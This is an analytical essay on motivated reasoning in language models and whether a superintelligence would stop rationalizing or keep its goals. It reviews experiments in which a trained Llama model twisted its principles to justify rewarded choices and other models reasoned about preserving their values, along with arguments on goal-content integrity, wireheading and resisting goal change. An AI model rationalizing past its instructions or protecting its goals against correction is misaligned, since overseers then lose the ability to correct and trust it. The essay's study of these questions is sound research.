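The human experiments mostly concerned loyalty to a group. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten language models in place of people. In one original study, participants read about a 2007 American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions, then checked whether the models' opinions varied between conditions as people's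 had.

The models mostly didn't match people. Pate and colleagues measured the match with a correlation that is 1 if the models and the people rank the conditions in the same order, and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy study, but the same model scored −0.26 on another study. The models still failed to match people when Pate and colleagues asked them to explain their ratings or, in one study, gave them demographic profiles to adopt.

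This counts against the idea that models trained on human writing will show motivated reasoning whenever a person would, but the models could still be biased in ways that people aren't. Many of the models also declined to answer, and only three answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons. Most of the tests gave the models no party to be loyal to, and a person with no party might not have moved toward one either.

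Pate and colleagues contrast their result with two studies from 2025. In one, Dash and colleagues assigned models personas with traits such as a political affiliation and reported that the models showed human-like motivated reasoning. In the other, Cho and colleagues found that assigning models an occupation and a goal affected their results. When a model is playing a role, its bias may be part of the role, just as an actor playing a committed partisan might misread a table about gun control because the character would.

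Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o would change its opinions to match something it had done. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then asked it to rate Putin without basing its answers on the essay. In some conversations they ordered it to write a particular essay, and in others they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how far the ratings moved toward the essay's position, in standard deviations from the ratings that followed an unrelated essay.

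| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

People also tend to change their opinions more when they think they chose to write the essay, perhaps because they then have to explain the choice to themselves. Lehr and colleagues expected choice to make no difference to GPT-4o, but it did. They found that the effect wasn't explained by GPT-4o writing better essays when it had a choice. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports that they confirmed the finding with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

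Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had developed something that works like a human self. A commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejects this, arguing that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers without anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues suggest that part of the shift may come from the essay still being in the conversation, since models continue whatever text they have, but they think this can't explain the effect of choice. The shift is still unlike a lasting change of mind, because the conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters. In a new conversation without the essay, GPT-4o would presumably rate Putin as it had before.

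### Comparisons between model sizes

If larger models rationalized much more or much less than small ones, that might indicate what to expect from a superintelligence. But the available comparisons mostly measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not how much the model rationalizes.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, that ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. On fairly easy questions, probes of the models' internal activations could predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models. When the largest model was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", a probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

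However, on difficult science questions, the probes became accurate only gradually, as the reasoning progressed. The easy questions mostly required recall, and a larger model can recall more, so it may recall an answer that a small model has to work out. Boppana and colleagues also found that the largest model reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often, per step, when the probe was confident throughout than when it was not, so its apparent reconsideration was at least partly real.

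*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models' answers depended more on their written reasoning, which at first seems to be the opposite trend. Its experiments altered steps in the reasoning of 25 models and measured whether their answers changed to match. The problems required models to keep track of several swaps, and no model of up to 14 billion parameters could solve them without writing anything down. Larger models may therefore write reasoning they don't need on easy questions and make better use of it on hard ones.

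*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that models often reach a point within a response after which further reasoning steps seem to have no effect on the answer. The steps before that point do appear to affect it.

Two other findings weakly suggest that more capable models are less easily swayed. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's study, hints changed the smallest model's answers most often, but that model also came from a different developer than the others. The LessWrong post *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes tests in which models were given a self-contradictory identity and rated how much they would like to switch to another. The identities were often stable, but less so in the more capable models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Like the findings on numeracy in people, these don't show whether motivated reasoning itself rises or falls with ability.

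### Belief, imitation or the prompt

Some of Howe and Carroll's results may come from how they worded their instructions. In the four choice settings, they asked the model what it thought the right answer was before telling it to work through the principles. A model that has learned to recommend immediate payoffs will probably do so at once and then have to discuss several principles that point the other way, which strongly encourages it to rationalize.

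Howe and Carroll correctly reply that the model had already seen the principles when it gave its first opinion, but that opinion could still influence everything it wrote afterwards. Their second set of tests is a better answer, because they told the model to follow the principles rigorously and didn't ask for its opinion first. The model obeyed more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. The wording therefore seems to account for part of the effect.

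Imitation could account for much of the rest. In human writing, people usually give reasons for what they recommend and claim to follow the principles they discuss. If training has made the model almost certain to recommend the immediate payoff, but its instructions require it to discuss long-term benefit, the most natural way to connect the two is to argue that the immediate payoff is better in the long term. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since both copies in the risky/safe setting had learned from the same human writing. Training gave each copy a conclusion to defend, and both probably learned how to defend one from human writing.

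It is harder to show that the model believed its excuses. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In their view, a model could sincerely believe its distorted reasoning and report it accurately, but they didn't test whether their model did.

Researchers could test whether the excuse affects what the model does elsewhere. In a new conversation, they could ask the copy that wrote "I may not even need it in a year" to help someone plan their savings. If it treated next year's money as nearly worthless there too, that would be some evidence of a distorted belief. If it gave sensible advice, the excuse was probably just something it wrote to get to its answer.

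*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses a test of this kind. Small models were trained on first-person reactions and then tested on other behavior, such as how often they said "I don't know" or stopped after someone told them they were wrong. Much of this behavior changed. These changes are better evidence of belief than a single sentence from a model, though the models might have learned to play a consistent character.

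Probes don't settle the matter either. Boppana and colleagues' probes detect which answer a model will give, although the paper calls this the model's "belief". A model can also contain information without accepting it. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could often identify the hinted answer even when the model had rejected it.

*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that a model's ability to respond sensibly to reasons in a chat doesn't show that it thinks by inference. If it doesn't think that way, it isn't reasoning, so it can't engage in motivated reasoning in the strict sense. This may not matter much in practice, because an AI agent that acts on a false claim about next year's money will make the same bad investments whether or not it believes the claim.

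Some other models have reasoned openly about preserving their values, which is goal retention without belief distortion.

### Rationalization without evolution

Something like rationalization can arise without evolution, given a trained preference, an instruction that conflicts with it and a requirement to write out reasons. Llama had no evolved drives and no ancestors who gained from deceiving others, but fewer than 250 training questions per setting were enough to make it twist its principles. Lacking that evolutionary history might not, then, keep a superintelligence from rationalizing. The first two conditions could easily occur by accident, because the trained objective may differ from what developers want, and developers often use written instructions to correct the difference.

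Llama may have picked up the habit of rationalizing from human writing, so it isn't entirely independent of human evolution. To rule this out, someone would have to find the same behavior in a system that learned to argue without human text.

The experiment is also weak evidence about a superintelligence. An eight-billion-parameter model may fail to detect that its argument contradicts its principles, or may be unable to do much about the contradiction if it does. Howe and Carroll find it hard to believe that a leading developer would train a model entirely on answers that conflict with its later instructions, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the training answers conflicted. The model could also answer their questions without written reasoning, so bad reasoning didn't stop it from giving the answers its training had rewarded. A system planning something difficult would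 need correct reasoning to succeed.

The experiment also doesn't show much about goal retention. The copy that preferred immediate payoffs kept choosing them when instructed otherwise, but it had never considered whether to keep that preference. It may only have had a habit of recommending one kind of option. Another ten rounds of training with the rewards reversed would probably have made it argue for delayed payoffs.

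## Would a much stronger reasoner stop rationalizing?

A small model like Howe and Carroll's may not detect when its arguments contradict its principles. A superintelligence could, but it might not check, just as people often make excuses they could see through if they tried. To stop rationalizing, a superintelligence would need a reason to look for bias in its own thinking and a way to correct what it found.

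### The instrumental argument for accurate beliefs

The usual argument is that false beliefs make plans fail. An agent that wants paperclips and overestimates its supply of steel will make fewer than it could have. False beliefs would also hinder an agent that wants to cure diseases or win at chess, so almost any final goal gives an agent an instrumental reason to want accurate beliefs. Bostrom therefore lists cognitive enhancement among the instrumental goals he expects many kinds of intelligent agent to share. He thinks the reason is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions that could become the first superintelligence, since it might then shape the whole future to its liking.

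A superintelligence might also correct itself much more easily than people can. People don't understand their own mental "machine code" and can do little to change their hardware, as Omohundro (2008) notes, so they rely on methods such as cognitive behavioral therapy. An AI that could read and rewrite its own program might find the cause of a bias and remove it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro points out that a system has to discover and install a more efficient algorithm only once, but keeps benefiting from it afterward. The same goes for removing a bias that affects every plan. He expects AI systems to treat their irrationalities as "opportunities for self-improvement" and to become about as rational as their resources allow.

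Omohundro also argues that irrational agents are open to exploitation. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will keep driving in circles, wasting time and energy. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can lose resources in this way unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Competition pushes an agent to fix only the weaknesses its competitors have found, but an AI studying its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them if this didn't take too many resources.

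However, *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the theorem shows only that such an agent can be exploited, and that it doesn't directly follow that the agent will be driven to become rational. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent with incoherent beliefs has little to lose from them if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and may save some effort by keeping them.

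The theorem also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because biased beliefs can be coherent. Suppose an agent's evidence supports only a 40% chance that an event will happen, but the agent gives it a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from these beliefs. But if the agent pays 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the event happens, it will lose 20 cents on average. The simpler argument about plans is therefore better, since it gives the agent a reason to avoid this loss even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

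### Why bias might survive

Greater ability would also help a superintelligence make excuses, since it could probably build a persuasive case for almost anything. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) claim in *Mindful Economics* that more educated and analytically able people are often more likely to explain away contrary evidence. But they rely partly on Kahan's experiments, whose main result has mostly failed to replicate. They also cite a study in which overconfidence about inflation and unemployment was unrelated to education, which fits better with bias staying constant as ability increases. A superintelligence would also be harder to fool, so if it judged its own excuses as skillfully as it made them, it might not accept them any more often than people accept theirs.

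A lack of feedback may be a bigger problem. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022), Drobner varied whether people expected to learn how well they had done on an IQ test (Batmanov and Grigoryeva, 2023), a result that mattered to their self-image. People who didn't expect to find out how they compared with others changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Those who knew they would find out at the end of the experiment responded to both about equally.

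A superintelligence could check many more of its beliefs than people can, but it would still have to wait to learn how its plans for the next thousand years turned out. It is also unclear what observation could show that it was wrong about what is worth doing. Drobner found that people rationalized even after getting their news, by changing how relevant they said the test was to their self-image. Presumably, people who couldn't dispute a bad result could still decide that the test didn't matter much. An AI that had to accept the facts might likewise become biased about how important they were.

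A biased reasoner may also see nothing to correct, because of what Kunda calls the illusion of objectivity. Knowing about the bias helps only partly. Bénabou and Tirole describe people who know they tend to forget bad news and so trust their memories less, but who still can't recover what they have forgotten.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people get good news about their ability and 50 get bad news, and that half of those with bad news later remember it as good. Then 75 people remember good news, and 50 of them are right. If they all know how common this mistake is, each of the 75 should think there is a 67% chance that the news really was good. The 25 who are wrong are less overconfident than they would be if they trusted their memories completely, but they are still badly mistaken. The group is not overconfident on average, since 75 people at 67% and 25 at 0% average out to 50%, but three-quarters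 of its members believe they probably got good news.

A superintelligence that kept complete records could avoid this particular problem by looking up what it had been told, but Bénabou and Tirole suggest why it might choose not to look. People who know they ignore bad news put little trust in good news and act on it cautiously, so ignoring bad news does them less harm. People who are usually honest with themselves act boldly on good news, which makes it dangerous for them to ignore bad news. Both groups therefore have a reason to continue as they are, and understanding one's own bias might not be enough to end it.

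### An illustrative model

A simple model can show when these arguments apply. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real mind.

Suppose that the evidence supports a credence of p in some claim, where a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The agent's actual credence is b. The agent gains s × b from holding the belief, perhaps because the belief is pleasant or impresses other people. It also loses k(b − p)² because the error leads to bad decisions. Its total payoff is:

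sb − k(b − p)²

If the agent raises b slightly, its gain grows at the rate s and its loss at the rate 2k(b − p). It does best where these rates are equal:

b = p + s/(2k)

If this is more than 1, the best credence is 1. The table shows some results when the evidence supports a credence of 0.4.

| Gain from believing (s) | Cost of error (k) | Best credence (b) | Payoff at 0.4 | Payoff at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
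| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.02 |

An agent with nothing to gain from the belief itself should always hold a credence of 0.4, as long as errors have some cost.

The loss from an error in a belief depends on how many decisions the agent bases on that belief. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, at a random price between 0 and 1. The agent buys the ticket if the price is below its credence. If its credence is 0.6 instead of 0.4, it overpays whenever the price is between the two. This happens 20% of the time, and the agent overpays by 0.1 on average, so its expected loss is 0.02. The formula gives the same loss when k is 0.5. If the agent used the belief in four such decisions, k would be 2, and its best credence would fall to 0.45. With a hundred decisions, it would fall to 0.402. A superintelligence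 that used the same beliefs in many large projects would therefore have much more to lose from bias than a person with an opinion about gun control.

Reasoning ability mainly affects p. Suppose a better reasoner sees that the same evidence supports a credence of only 0.3. If s is 0.2 and k is 0.5, its best credence is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the weaker reasoner. That credence is closer to the truth but still too high by 0.2. The numerate people in Stagnaro and colleagues' study were likewise more accurate but no less biased. In the model, ability reduces the bias only if it also gives the agent less to gain from the belief or more to lose from mistakes. More capable agents may well have more to lose from mistakes, since they can take on more projects.

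The model can also include excuses, by letting the agent move its credence only as far as it can justify to itself. An agent that would do best at 0.6 but can't justify more than 0.5 stops at 0.5. If it gets better at arguing, it can reach 0.6, but it has no reason to go to 0.9, where its payoff would be only 0.055. An agent with nothing to gain from the belief has no reason to make excuses for it, however good it is at making them.

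### Economic and Bayesian models of belief

Bénabou and Tirole's theory rests on a similar trade-off between accuracy and desirability. They treat beliefs as goods that people produce, consume and invest in. They expect the most distortion where being wrong does the individual little harm, as in politics, and where a person has a larger stake in the answer. In one experiment they describe, people predicted a series of events and then learned how much money they stood to make from each outcome. They showed a significant tendency to reverse predictions that meant a low payoff. Loyalty to their earlier opinions would have led them to keep those predictions, so this is better evidence of motivation than most of the experiments on numeracy provide.

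According to Bénabou and Tirole, people value some beliefs because they are pleasant, some because they help persuade others, as Trivers suggested, and some because they help resist temptation. Someone who expects to feel lazy tomorrow may benefit from exaggerating today how much hard work helps, much as parents tell their children that homework always helps. The distortion can also go the other way, as when a successful student who needs to keep studying tells herself that her earlier exams were easy. This corresponds to a negative value of s in the model above.

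An AI would have no use for this kind of encouragement if it reliably carried out its own plans, but it might need encouragement if, like the Civilization player, it tended to abandon those plans for something more immediately rewarding.

In *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli proposes that people form beliefs in two unconscious stages. They first use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. They then accept the hypothesis with the highest expected value, given what they would gain or lose by accepting it if it were true and if it were false. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stood to gain if God existed. Rigoli suggests that people already choose many of their beliefs in a similar way.

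In one of his examples, a person unconsciously judges that there is a 20% chance that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this belief is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so accepting it has an expected value of (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 2), or 3.6. If rejecting it has an expected value of 2, she will consciously believe it despite having judged it unlikely.

Rigoli's model treats belief as a choice between hypotheses, whereas the simpler model above adjusts a credence by degrees, but the bias depends on much the same things in both. In Rigoli's example, a man called James gets a bonus for sticking to a view he has already expressed. A correct belief is otherwise worth 5 to him and a wrong one 2. Without the bonus, he would hold his view only while it was more than 50% likely. With a bonus of 1, he holds it until its probability falls below 33%. If a correct belief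 were worth 11 instead of 5, he would give up his view at 44% with the same bonus. The bonus lowers his threshold by its own size divided by twice the difference in value between a correct and a wrong belief, which has the same form as s/(2k).

Rigoli's two-stage model also distinguishes wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. James might be happier in a world without climate change, but he would be happier there whatever he believed, so this gives him no reason to deny climate change. The model therefore doesn't predict a general bias toward optimism, and Rigoli reports that experiments have found mixed evidence of one. It does predict that people will lean toward whichever answer would do less harm if wrong.

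Rigoli's main evidence for this is an experiment about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some are poisonous. Participants rated the child as more likely to pick a poisonous one if the father could respond to their estimate by building a fence. On Rigoli's account, they gave higher estimates because a low one could now lead to the child's death. But they may have exaggerated the danger to get the fence built, without believing it was any greater.

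Rigoli acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much motivation affects belief. He also uses "belief" only for conscious mental states, so applying his model to an AI extends it beyond its intended subject.

### What would a superintelligence gain from a false belief?

An agent that wants paperclips to exist gains nothing from overestimating how many there are. In the illustrative model, s is zero for this agent, so it should believe whatever the evidence supports. The same should be true of most agents whose goals concern the world outside them, unless they also value ignorance or others judge them by what they know.

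Other exceptions depend on how developers define a goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to win games, the register is useful only as a record. If the goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, the robot can stop playing and just increase the number. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains gave up food and sex to keep pressing a button.

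Wireheading differs from belief distortion because the robot may know that it hasn't won any games. It would have a reason to deceive itself only if its goal were to believe that it was winning. An AI trained to have high confidence in its own success might come close to this, since it would value that confidence whether or not it was justified.

Very capable agents may be less likely to have goals of this kind. Tomasik (2014) suggests that a smart enough agent would realize that faking its reward signals would leave its present goals less satisfied, though he calls this argument speculative. The argument also works only if the agent's goals are already about the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent that cares only about maximizing its reward may be unable to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.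 That would make such an agent less of a concern here, but more advanced reward maximizers might model themselves.

An agent that could inspect its own reasoning would find it harder to deceive itself, even if it stood to gain from doing so. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people can manipulate their own beliefs only if they don't see too clearly what they are doing, although a thin excuse is often enough. An AI that examined its own reasoning would find both the credence its evidence supported and the higher one it was using. It could then hardly keep holding the higher one sincerely, unless it could also erase what it had found. But an agent that valued the belief would also have a reason not to examine its reasoning.

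A superintelligence with goals about the world would probably stop most of its rationalizing if it could examine itself and didn't need anyone's approval. The argument is much weaker for a system that learned to value approval, or its own confidence, as an end in itself.

### Remedies short of perfection

Developers could also try to reduce bias themselves. One proposal is to reward an AI for doing well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets, so that errors on any subject the questions cover would reduce its reward. Developers could also reward it for using habits of reasoning that have led to good predictions, so that it would find it harder to argue for a false belief even under pressure. Byrnes thinks rewarding good forecasts is a good idea, but he wouldn't want forecasting well to be the only motivation of the kind of AI he expects.

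Forecasting can train an AI only on questions that are eventually answered. The AI might learn to be fair about those and remain biased about the rest, much as Drobner's participants were fair only when they expected to learn their results. Developers could test for this by including questions that seem unanswerable to the AI but whose answers the developers know.

Another approach is to have the AI judge the evidence before it knows which conclusion would suit it. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which pairs of people argued opposite sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Those who learned their side before reading the case disagreed widely about what would be fair and how the judge had ruled, while those who learned it afterward disagreed much less. A superintelligence could do something similar by giving the evidence to a copy of itself that didn't know what the answer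 was for. This would work less well if the copy could guess the purpose, or if both cared about the same outcome.

Byrnes doubts that there is a clean fix for motivated reasoning in the kind of brain-like AI he has in mind, in which attractive thoughts get more attention. A reader of his post on valence asked whether such an AI could handle thoughts differently depending on its task. The thought "the widget will fail" should count against a design when the AI is choosing between designs, but should encourage the AI to continue when it is looking for flaws. If the AI's program kept these two tasks separate, the AI might be able to look for flaws without being discouraged by finding them.

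Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that programmers couldn't neatly separate an AI's planning from its search for problems, because he suspects that useful thinking often mixes the two. The AI would also need a common measure of value to decide how much time to spend on each, and he thinks it would have to learn to adjust that choice to the circumstances.

Byrnes puts more hope in learned habits, such as imagining that a plan has failed and asking why. He says, only partly as a joke, that people who want AIs to have accurate beliefs should give them *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book about trying to see things as they are. A smart enough AI would probably see the value of such habits without being told, and a superintelligence could invent better ones. Byrnes expects these habits to control wishful thinking but not eliminate it. But an AI would also have to apply them to the conclusions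 it liked best, which is where people most often fail to use them.

### Which biases would go first?

A superintelligence would probably first correct practical beliefs that it tests often and uses in many plans, such as how much steel it has or how much weight a bridge can bear. Even people are seldom biased about whether they packed an umbrella. An AI's beliefs about its own skills should also improve quickly if it uses those skills every day.

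A system that learns only from results would be slow to correct biased beliefs about the distant future. But a system that examined its own design, as Omohundro expects, could foresee that an overoptimistic forecast would ruin a thousand-year project, and correct the bias before starting. Whether it corrected a bias would then depend on how important the forecast was, rather than on how soon anyone could check it.

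Some beliefs might stay biased because correcting them isn't worth the effort. Bostrom notes that an agent gains nothing from information that will never affect its decisions, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. A superintelligence might never correct a slightly flattering account of a long-finished project, and this would do little harm unless it used the account to plan something else.

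The biases that last longest would probably be those that benefit the system and that no result could clearly expose. Suppose an AI has learned to value its users' approval, and believes that giving people what they ask for is best for them. Evidence about their health or income might count against this belief, but the AI could decide that those things matter less than their satisfaction. If the AI gained nothing from the belief, the lack of a clear test would be a reason for it to be uncertain, but wouldn't push it toward either answer. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips gains nothing from believing that paperclips are good for humanity, unless it still has to convince humans of it.

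## Without rationalization, would an agent keep its goals?

A superintelligence that corrected every flattering belief it held about paperclips might still want to make them, or it might lose interest. Human motivated reasoning is compatible with both outcomes, because a rationalization can defend a goal that a person would keep anyway or sustain one that they would otherwise drop.

### A tool or a shield

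One view, which we can call the tool reading, is that people want something first and then use their reasoning, good or bad, to get it. Franklin wanted the cod and found a way around Tryon's argument against eating it. If he hadn't found one, he might have skipped the fish that day, but he would still have wanted it. The philosopher David Hume's view of motivation supports this reading. As Bostrom summarizes it, beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about making AI safe, quotes Hume's remark that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. If Hume was right, an agent that stopped rationalizing would keep its goals and make fewer mistakes in pursuing them.

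On the shield reading, rationalization protects a goal that a person would give up after examining it honestly. For example, a religious believer might refuse to read a book because he is afraid it would change his mind. He seems to expect that he would lose his faith if he considered the arguments fairly. If human goals generally need this kind of protection, a clearer reasoner would drop them, and the human evidence would count against the orthogonality thesis.

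People who understand why they crave sugar fit the tool reading better. Sweet food was scarce for their ancestors, and those who sought it out got calories they needed. Sweets are now cheap and the craving does harm, but knowing this doesn't make a doughnut less appealing. The craving never depended on excuses, so it remains when people stop making them.

Both examples are ambiguous. The book mainly threatens the believer's belief that God exists. His goal of going to services depends on that belief, so it may be only instrumental. If his final goal is to live as he should, he could lose his faith and keep that goal. He may also avoid the book because he thinks it is wrong but clever enough to persuade him.

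Whether an agent keeps its goals also depends on what we mean by a goal. In the sugar example, a woman who learns what sugar does to her may still crave it, but stop eating it and wish the craving would go away. She has kept her goal if a goal is a drive, but not if it is something she acts on or approves of. Much of the disagreement about human evidence comes from using different definitions.

### Four ways a bad goal could survive

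Müller and Cannon list four reasons a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but go on acting as before. Müller and Cannon find all four implausible, since people sometimes do change their goals and act on the new ones.

Häggström agrees with them about the first and the last. An AI that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't count as a superintelligence. In AI research, a goal is whatever the system acts to achieve, so a machine that kept making paperclips after "revising" its goal wouldn't have revised it. By this standard, the woman who gave up sugar has changed her goal, even if she still craves sugar.

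He is unsure whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. It would certainly reflect on its instrumental ones, since choosing good steps toward a goal is much of what intelligence is for. People seem to benefit from stepping back to look at their lives as a whole, and they do this more than other animals. He says that, "extrapolating wildly", one might expect a superintelligence to do it even more, but that this could depend on its design.

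Häggström's main argument is about the third possibility, that the agent would reflect but keep its goal. Bostrom calls the reason for this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and only a million by switching, it will keep its goal.

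Arbital illustrates the same idea with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he could foresee the murders. He might also foresee that he would be perfectly happy with his new desires, but that wouldn't make the pill any more attractive to him now.

Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer can both keep their goals without believing anything false. This casts some doubt on what the believer's behavior shows, because a paperclip maximizer that expected a book on ecology to change its final goal would have a reason not to read it, even if it was completely honest with itself. An observer would see the same behavior from the believer and the maximizer.

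The argument applies only to final goals, and Bostrom lists exceptions even for those. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals to please others who prefer different ones. It might delete part of a complicated goal that takes up a lot of memory and would hardly ever matter. Or it might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as one motivated by compassion.

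Häggström gives a more dramatic exception, in which a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy any paperclips it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximizer gives up its goal. Häggström notes that this might not work on an agent that followed functional decision theory, a newer theory of rational choice designed partly to make agents resistant to blackmail.

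Apart from the agent that already wanted to become compassionate, the agents in these examples change their goals because their old goals favor the change. None of them discovers that its old goal wasn't worth having, which is what Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to do.

### Why people change their goals

Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals is a symptom of confusion, not a sign of greater intelligence. People don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different aims until one suits them. This confusion also makes it easy for other people and the surrounding culture to influence them. The paperclip maximizer knows exactly what it wants, so it doesn't need to search for a goal.

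Some changes of heart may well be changes in what people believe about their goals, while the goals themselves stay the same. For example, a law student who quits to become a carpenter might say she has discovered that she never cared about prestige. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he says that we want our beliefs about our final goals to be able to change.

But people who aren't confused also revise their goals. In one of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult playing chess with a small child decides the point is for both to enjoy the game, and lets the child win. She knows she would like to win and would like the child to be happy, and she judges that the child's happiness matters more. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. An agent with a single final goal never has this reason to reflect. But training might give an AI several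 tendencies, such as a chatbot's tendencies to be correct and to be agreeable, and the AI could then weigh them against each other much as the adult does.

The philosopher Leonard Dung offers two other replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He suggests that people may revise many of their aims but don't revise basic drives such as eating and breathing, and that those drives may be the proper comparison for an AI's final goal. A hunger striker still gets hungry, but she stops eating, and by Häggström's standard a goal is what an agent acts to achieve. If we count only drives as final goals, people can hardly ever revise one, whatever they do with their lives.

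Dung's other reply is that people and AI systems may differ. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward separately from the system's ability to learn, and a sophisticated model can learn to maximize something as simple as a game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung takes this as some evidence that a superintelligence trained this way could have almost any goal. However, the goal a system ends up with may differ from the reward its developers chose. Dung also leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world problems.

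The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to that. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because he had assumed that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

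The same move would make it impossible to learn anything from people. Whenever someone gave up a goal, a defender of the tool reading could say it had never been their final goal. A defender of the shield reading could say that people who kept a goal after examining it must still have a hidden excuse. To test either reading, we need to decide what someone's final goal is before we know whether they keep it.

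### The argument from moral realism

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Some of them would say that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is making a mistake, because agony matters just as much on a Tuesday. They would expect a clear enough thinker to see this and start to care, and also to see that paperclips aren't worth much. A superintelligence would have to know a lot of mathematics, which nobody discovers by observation, so it's not obvious why moral truths should be out of its reach. If this is right, people's excuses for bad goals may well keep them from recognizing a moral truth.

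Müller and Cannon trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more motivated to follow it. *Superintelligence 9*, a LessWrong post, describes a strong version of this idea, in which true moral beliefs motivate an agent so powerfully that they override its supposed final goals.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone wouldn't make a superintelligent agent give up its goals. A sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to find out what the moral truths are, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". For example, if the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality, a Go-playing superintelligence could recognize that killing everyone would break them and still care only about winning at Go. Häggström is skeptical that all three conditions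 hold, but he doesn't rule it out, and he accepts that most of his case for stable goals fails if they do.

Comparing ethics with mathematics gives some reason to think that a superintelligence could know moral truths. *Superintelligence 9* adds that people would guide the early development of AI, and would presumably try to make it form true beliefs about the world. But people can't test an AI's beliefs about value the way they can test its beliefs about bridges, by seeing whether the bridges stand up. Mathematicians can also expose many errors by deriving contradictions from them, but the man who ignores Tuesdays doesn't contradict himself. A reasoner could therefore remove every inconsistency from its views and still agree with him.

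Dung quotes a 2020 survey of philosophers on the other two conditions. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that moral judgments are tied to motivation, while 45% favored the opposite view, externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share even lower. Most specialists therefore probably don't accept the combination of views the argument needs, though a survey can't settle whether those views are correct.

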